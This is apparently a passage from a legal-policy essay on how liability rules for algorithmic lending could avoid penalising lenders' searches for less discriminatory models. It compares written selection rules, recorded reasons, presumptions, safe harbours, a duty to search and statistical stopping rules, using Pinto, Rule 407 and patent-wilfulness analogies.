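In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and its engineers had considered changes that cost a few dollars each. According to trial evidence, improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank at much higher speeds. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial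 judge reduced to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award and criticised Ford for weighing lives against profits.

The jury's evidence did not include the well-known "Pinto memo", which valued a life at $200,000. Ford had written that memo for a federal regulator, and it covered fuel leaks in rollovers of cars in general. A jury did see a similar document in a 1999 case against General Motors, over a Chevrolet Malibu fire that burned six people. In it, a GM engineer had estimated in 1973 that deaths from fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 per car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, the judge cut this to $1.09 billion, and the parties later settled.

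The economist Kip Viscusi tested this reaction in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) by asking nearly 500 jury-eligible adults to set punitive damages in imaginary cases about unsafe cars. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. Participants tended to punish companies more for doing this analysis. They also tended to award more when the company had put a higher value on life, although a higher value would lead a company to choose safer designs. One explanation is that participants used the company's figure as a starting point for the award.

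This result is awkward for the law because courts commonly ask whether the benefits of a safer design exceed its costs, and a company that asks the same question in writing may have to pay higher damages. But Viscusi's participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury, and the experiment did not measure whether companies respond by doing less analysis.

There is some evidence that firms write less down when they fear lawsuits. In 2014 the lawyer Anton Valukas investigated General Motors' slow response to a deadly fault in its ignition switches. He reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want notes. A GM training presentation from 2008 had also told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap". This suggests that fear of lawsuits made GM more secretive, but it does not show that GM tested fewer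 designs.

A lender that rejected B is in much the same position as Ford, because it too considered a way to reduce the harm and decided against it. An executive's note that B was "not worth the cost" could affect a jury the way a memo about the price of a life does. The comparison is less exact on damages. A judge, not a jury, decides Title VII claims based only on disparate impact, and punitive damages are not available. The credit statute caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual. The Fair Housing Act has no cap for private plaintiffs, so the danger is greatest for mortgage lenders, though to win punitive damages an applicant would generally have to show at least reckless indifference to her rights.

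### Repairs after an accident

When a defendant makes a repair or other improvement after somebody is hurt, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the plaintiff from using it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct or a defect in a product. One justification is that a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault, because people learn from accidents. The other is that a defendant might hesitate to make a repair if it could be used as evidence of fault.

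The protection has exceptions. A plaintiff can use the repair as evidence for another purpose, such as proving that it was feasible when the defendant disputes this. Courts have also distinguished a repair from the investigation behind it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), the Tenth Circuit did not extend the protection to a stress test carried out after a crash, because the test was not itself a remedy.

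Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March and switches from A to B in June. Rule 407 might prevent her from using the switch to show that the lender was at fault in March. If the lender denied that it could have used B earlier, she could probably use the switch to prove that it could. This is consistent with how the Seventh Circuit treated the later promotions in *Adams*. But the rule would not cover the report on B, because the lender produced the report before refusing her. The rule also protects people who make improvements, and a lender that rejects B has not made one. Rule 407 is therefore a reasonable model for protecting a lender that later adopts B, but a poor one if the lender keeps A.

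The rule probably has little effect on repairs. A defendant that knows about a danger already has a strong reason to remove it, because a second victim could prove that the defendant knew.

### Engineers who do not read patents

Under patent law, a company can be liable for infringing a patent it did not know existed, but its damages may be higher if it did know. A court may increase damages up to threefold for wilful infringement, and a company that never knew of a patent can hardly have infringed it wilfully. In a 2003 report, *To Promote Innovation*, the Federal Trade Commission described testimony that, for this reason, some companies told their engineers not to read patents. The rule was therefore undermining one purpose of publishing patents, which is to let engineers learn from them.

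The Commission recommended limiting the extra damages to infringers that had deliberately copied an invention or received written notice from the patent's owner, so that reading a patent would not be enough. Until 2004, courts could count a company's failure to produce a lawyer's opinion on the patent against it. In 2011, Congress barred patent owners from using a company's failure to obtain legal advice as proof of wilfulness. But in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), the Supreme Court made the extra damages easier to obtain again, and held that courts should judge an infringer by what it knew when it acted.

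The testimony is evidence that the threat of higher damages can discourage people from looking, but it does not show how many engineers stopped reading patents or how much they would have learned. The incentive not to look is also stronger for engineers than for lenders, because there are millions of patents and an engineer can often design a product without reading any. A lender has to compare candidate models anyway, but it can avoid calculating their disparities, so a rule that increased damages for known alternatives would be most likely to discourage that calculation.

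Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a case about encouraging others to infringe a patent, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A lender that measured A's disparity at 15 points, suspected that other candidates would do better and then forbade its staff to check might meet a similar test, but one that had never measured any model's disparity probably would not.

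## What rule could punish bad faith without punishing search?

Three hypothetical lenders all deploy model A. The first decided before testing that it would accept a fairer model if expected profit fell by no more than 5%. Model B would have cut profit by 20% on the earlier profit figures, so the lender kept A. The second decided to deploy the fairest candidate within half a percentage point of the best accuracy. B qualified, but an executive chose A and gave no reason. The third trained A and never measured its disparity.

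The second lender's conduct comes closest to bad faith, and the third avoided learning anything that an applicant could use against it. A rule that punished every rejection would punish the first two lenders alike and spare the third. Several other designs might work better, alone or together.

### Judging the lender on the data it had

Laufer and colleagues would use only data from before deployment to decide whether a firm did wrong. The lender would have to show that its choice was reasonable given that data. An applicant could still argue that the results favoured another model at the time, or that the lender tested on unrepresentative people, but she could not win by pointing to a model that looked fairer only later.

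This protects a lender from bad luck, but not the lender that overrode its own rule, because B already had a 7-point advantage when the executive chose A.

How the rule treats a lender that never measured disparity depends on what counts as the data it had. If a court considers only the figures the lender calculated, it will find none that favoured another model. The court would do better to ask what an ordinary analysis of the lender's records would have shown. A lender could still game the rule by testing on so few people that hardly any difference between models stood out from the noise. The court would then need to know how many records the lender left out.

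### Writing the selection rule first

A lender could also commit in writing to a selection rule and a performance tolerance before it sees any disparities. In court, it would produce the dated document and show that it had complied. The applicant could still argue that the rule was unreasonable or that the lender departed from it.

This would change how many lenders work. Participants in *The Fair Lending Model* said their firms nearly always set the threshold ad hoc, leaving model-performance staff and fair-lending staff to "hash it out". Some measured performance by accuracy, others by forecast dollar losses. One participant said developers whose model scored 0.5 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) also reports that few institutions apply rigid rules when they consider alternatives.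 Some of the people interviewed wanted regulators to give them a number.

At some lenders, developers already finish the best-performing model before they measure disparity. These lenders could conveniently set the tolerance between the two steps.

A written rule would help the lender with the profit limit prove that it did not invent its objection after seeing B. It would hurt the lender that overrode its own rule, because that lender had already decided that a model like B was good enough. That lender might have had a sound reason for an exception, but it would have to state it.

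A lender could game this design by writing down a tolerance of zero. Committing early shows that a firm did not tailor its rule to the results, but the rule could still be unreasonable. A court would still have to compare the tolerance with the losses the firm accepts elsewhere, as Upstart's monitor tried to do. A lender could also test its models privately and write the rule afterwards. That would be harder if an outside auditor withheld the test data until the lender submitted its rule.

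### Giving a reason for each serious rejection

A lender that tests a hundred candidates should not have to write 99 explanations, most of which would be boilerplate. It could explain only why it rejected candidates that met the tolerance and had a disparity lower than the deployed model's by more than sampling error would easily account for. If the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, as in the earlier example, a reasonable cut-off would be two standard errors, or 2.8 points. If the deployed model, A, has a disparity of 15 points, rejecting a candidate at 14 would need no explanation, but rejecting B, at 8, would.

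The lender would have to produce a reason, written before deployment, for rejecting the less discriminatory model. The applicant could try to prove that the reason was false or that the lender had ignored the same problem in other models. "Expected profit was 20% lower and our limit is 5%" is easy to check against the test results. A court should give less weight to "not worth the cost", which is much harder to check, unless the lender can supply the figures behind it.

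Firms could respond by using stock phrases drafted by lawyers or by keeping no reports. The rule therefore works only if a lender with no recorded reason is worse off than one with a weak reason.

### Presumptions and safe harbours

A legislature could tell courts to presume that a lender had no need for A if the lender rejected a serious candidate without recording why. The presumption would be rebuttable, so it would hold only until the lender disproved it. The lender that overrode its rule would face this presumption but could rebut it with evidence about defaults or costs. The lender with the profit limit would not face it. In employment cases, Congress would probably have to amend Title VII because it requires the worker to prove the alternative.

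A presumption can also favour the firm. Colorado enacted one in its AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, the presumption would have applied to firms that followed risk-management frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, or ISO, its international counterpart. It was never tested, because the state repealed the Act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, reports that the change also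 removed the duty of care and the requirement for risk-management programmes. Discrimination claims will now depend on Colorado's existing civil rights law.

A safe harbour is stronger than a presumption because it protects a firm that meets its conditions even if a plaintiff later proves that a fairer model existed. The self-test privilege lets a lender withhold its results, but a safe harbour for reasonable searches would require the lender to reveal them. The safe harbour could protect lenders only from damages, and exclude any lender that found a serious candidate for a fairer model and cannot justify rejecting it. An applicant could still prove that the search was a sham, or ask the court to order a change of model.

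Firms could game a safe harbour by satisfying a checklist. The Colorado presumption had this weakness, because a firm can follow a general framework for managing AI risk without comparing the disparities of two candidate models.

California has neither a presumption nor a safe harbour. Its 2025 employment rules make testing for bias relevant evidence and let a court weigh "the quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of that testing (quoted in Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*). Employers don't have to test, according to CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*. But a failure to test can count against them, so Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* describes the rules as an indirect requirement to audit.

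California's approach could distinguish three employers that behaved like the three lenders. An employer would get little credit for an old or narrow test, and one that found B and ignored it would have to defend its response. But no employer can know in advance how much credit it will get for testing, and the example in the section on incentives suggests that a firm searches less when it doubts that courts will accept good reasons for rejecting a model.

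### A duty to search

A written rule, a recorded reason or a safe harbour does not by itself create a penalty for the lender that never measured disparity. A duty to search does. Black and colleagues would require every firm that uses models for credit, housing or employment to have four processes:

1. Collect or infer the demographic information needed to measure disparate impact, and limit its use for other purposes.
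2. Measure the model's disparate impact before deployment and regularly afterwards.
3. Search for less discriminatory models, both during development and whenever a disparity appears later. The firm must record when it ended the search and why it thought it had done enough.
4. Decide when to adopt a less discriminatory model, and put it into use.

A court or regulator would presume that a firm had failed in its duty if it lacked any of these processes, could not prove that it had them, or refused to disclose how they worked. Having all four would not give the firm a safe harbour, because the applicant could still show that it had carried them out badly, or propose an alternative that it had overlooked.

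Black and colleagues also discuss how much a firm should spend. They would not let a firm count money already spent on a model it should never have deployed. A firm should make any change that pays for itself, such as buying extra data that reduces disparity and improves accuracy enough to cover the cost. Beyond that, they would expect more from a firm with a larger disparity, and would compare its efforts with published research and its competitors' efforts.

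A firm could meet such a duty with a token search, and comparing the firm with its competitors would not reveal this if they all ran token searches too. The table shows how each design, used alone, would treat the three lenders.

| Design | Lender with a profit limit | Lender that overrode its rule | Lender that never measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on data from before deployment | Safe from hindsight, but must defend rejecting B | B already looked better, so no protection | Exposed only if the court considers what its records would have shown |
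| Selection rule written first | Followed it, but must defend the 5% limit | Broke it | Has no rule to break |
| Reason for each serious rejection | Has one | Has none | Rejected nothing |
| Presumption against unexplained rejections | Does not apply | Applies, but the lender can rebut it | Does not apply |
| Safe harbour for a reasonable search | Protected if the search and the limit were reasonable | Not protected | Not protected, but no worse off than before |
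| Duty to search and adopt | Met, if the limit was reasonable | Searched, but failed to adopt | Breached |

Only the duty to search reliably covers the third lender. The written rule and the recorded reason are the most useful for distinguishing the first lender from the second. These designs are compatible, and combining them would treat all three lenders differently.

### When is a search long enough?

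Both a duty and a safe harbour require some way to decide when a firm has searched enough. For one part of the search, retraining the same kind of model, a firm could use the stopping rule from Hays and colleagues. The firm keeps training while the expected fall in disparity from one more model exceeds *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of training that model and *b* is the value the firm places on each point of disparity it removes. It cannot observe the expected fall, so it calculates an upper limit:

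1. It fixes a random training procedure, a minimum accuracy, and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%.
2. It trains a model, measures the disparity on held-out data, and keeps track of the lowest figure so far.
3. It calculates the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat that figure. After *t* models, where *t* is at least 2, this is 1 − ((*t* − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)). After 100 models it is 7.4%.
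4. It multiplies that chance by the largest possible improvement. If the best model has a disparity of 8 points, the next can improve on it by at most 8, so the upper limit on the expected fall is 0.59 points.
5. It stops when the upper limit drops below *c*/*b*, and deploys the model with the lowest measured disparity.

The limits have at least a 95% chance of being valid at every stage at once, so the firm can check after each model without weakening the guarantee. The method also assumes that the error from picking the lowest of many measurements does not shrink as the search continues, so real improvements are on average no larger than measured ones.

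Hays and colleagues tested the stopping rule on public data about incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgage applications in New York, which they treat as examples of credit and housing decisions. The gains from retraining were tiny after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten, but the rule usually continued for tens of models too long, and for longer with the mortgage data. The extra models cost very little, since the team trained about four million for roughly $165, although a lender with far more data would pay more per model.

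The upper limit is very cautious, however. With the earlier figures of $500 per model and $50,000 per point, *c*/*b* is 0.01 points. If the best disparity stayed at 8 points, the firm would have to train about 9,700 models to reach that threshold. This would cost nearly $4.9 million, although the firm values removing all 8 points at only $400,000. Whatever the values of *b* and *c*, with a 5% chance of error and no further assumptions, the certificate costs at least about as much as removing all the remaining disparity would be worth to the firm, and usually several times more.

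A firm can lower the limit by making assumptions. If better models are at least as rare as worse ones, the limit halves. If the firm has good reason to think no candidate could have a disparity below 5 points, the largest possible improvement falls from 8 points to 3. An applicant could challenge either assumption.

The method may be more useful in reverse. Hays and colleagues suggest using a firm's decision to stop searching to infer the value it implicitly places on reducing disparity. Suppose the lender can afford only 100 models and stops there, when the upper limit is 0.59 points. At $500 per model, the certificate justifies stopping only if the lender values a one-point reduction at less than about $850. A court could then ask whether that value is defensible.

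The certificate covers only the training procedure that the firm chose. It does not show whether other facts about applicants, better data or a different prediction target would have produced a fairer model. Black and colleagues cite research on tax audits in which researchers reduced disparity without new data by predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether the taxpayer had underpaid. Retraining the original model thousands of times would not have revealed this option.

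A lender could exploit this gap by retraining a type of model that hardly changes between runs, then truthfully reporting that further retraining would not help. Hays and colleagues say that a firm should move on to other parts of development once retraining stops helping. They add that a regulator might conclude that a firm misdirected its effort if it trained a million models when a hundred would have been enough.

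### Proving that no fairer model exists

For simple models, a firm can sometimes prove that it has found the least discriminatory option, rather than stopping at a reasonable point. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that either finds a fairer linear model, which adds up weighted facts about an applicant, or proves that none exists on the data it searches. The method looks for the weights that give the smallest disparity without exceeding the lender's current rate of refusing good borrowers or of approving defaulters. As it searches, the software keeps the best model found so far and a lower bound on the disparity that any linear model within those limits could achieve. When the best model's disparity equals that bound, the software has proved that no such model has a smaller disparity.

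The 18 audits used three public datasets and ran for at most one hour each. Every audit found a fairer model, and in 14 of them the software proved that it had found the best one. The audits measured disparity as the difference between groups in how often the model refused good borrowers, though the method can use selection-rate disparity instead.

The results were weaker on separate test data from new people. The alternative had a smaller disparity than the original in 15 of the 18 audits, but their figures show that it was at least as good on both error rates in only two. In one audit of German Credit, the original approved 34.4% of the people who would default, while the alternative approved 62.3%. A court needs to know what will happen with next year's applicants, and a proof about one dataset does not settle that. Gillis and colleagues treat a fairer model as evidence that the lender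 should revisit its work, not as a model that it must adopt.

Model B would fail Gillis and colleagues' strictest test because it approves 140 of the 900 people who would default, or 15.6%, compared with 13.9% for A. B would pass if the lender allowed this rate to rise by up to two percentage points. Gillis and colleagues also warn that a lender could choose a measure of disparity that lets it claim no less discriminatory alternative exists. A proof that no fairer linear model exists does not rule out a fairer model of another type.

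No known method can provide such a proof quickly in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. Laufer and colleagues prove this by relating it to the subset sum problem, the task of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. The lender faces a similar problem when it chooses which kinds of applicants to approve so that the groups' approval rates balance. The result does not establish how slow the best method must be, and some cases are easy, such as the audits that finished within minutes.

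It would therefore be unreasonable to hold a firm liable for failing to find the least discriminatory model. But computational difficulty is a poor excuse for missing a significant improvement, because getting close to the smallest disparity is much easier than reaching it, at least for a firm with full information.

The test in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* may miss a less discriminatory alternative when the dataset is small, so a lender should not present a failure to find one as proof that its model is the fairest available.

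### Damages for the past, orders for the future

A court could also use the distinction that Laufer and colleagues draw between earlier and later data to choose the remedy. It would award damages only if the lender chose badly given the data available before deployment, but would use all later data to decide which model the lender should use from then on.

Suppose the lender had also tested a model C, with the same accuracy as A and a disparity of 14.5 points, compared with A's 15. It could not tell which was fairer and chose A. Two years later, A's disparity among actual applicants is 16 points, and C's would have been 9. The court could order the lender to switch to C without awarding damages for the two years. An applicant could seek damages from the start for the lender's rejection of model B, where the statute allows them, because B already had a clear advantage in the lender's own report.

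This split would reduce the penalty for searching. A lender faces the risk of an order whether or not it tested the fairer model, so it gains less by avoiding the test. Avoiding it still helps the lender somewhat, because a report in its files makes the applicant's case easier to prove. Title VII already works partly this way. It excludes damages for disparate impact, although courts can still order back pay.

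A court could not be sure that C would still be as accurate as A, because nobody knows whether the people A refused would have repaid. The court could order the lender to test C on recent borrowers before switching, or to introduce it gradually and watch defaults.

A lender might exploit the split by keeping A until somebody sued, expecting nothing worse than an order. To prevent this, the court should not fix the cut-off for damages permanently at the day of deployment. Black and colleagues would require firms to keep measuring disparity after deployment. Once those measurements clearly favour C, a lender that keeps A is making a new choice, and the court can judge its later refusals on what the lender knew by then.
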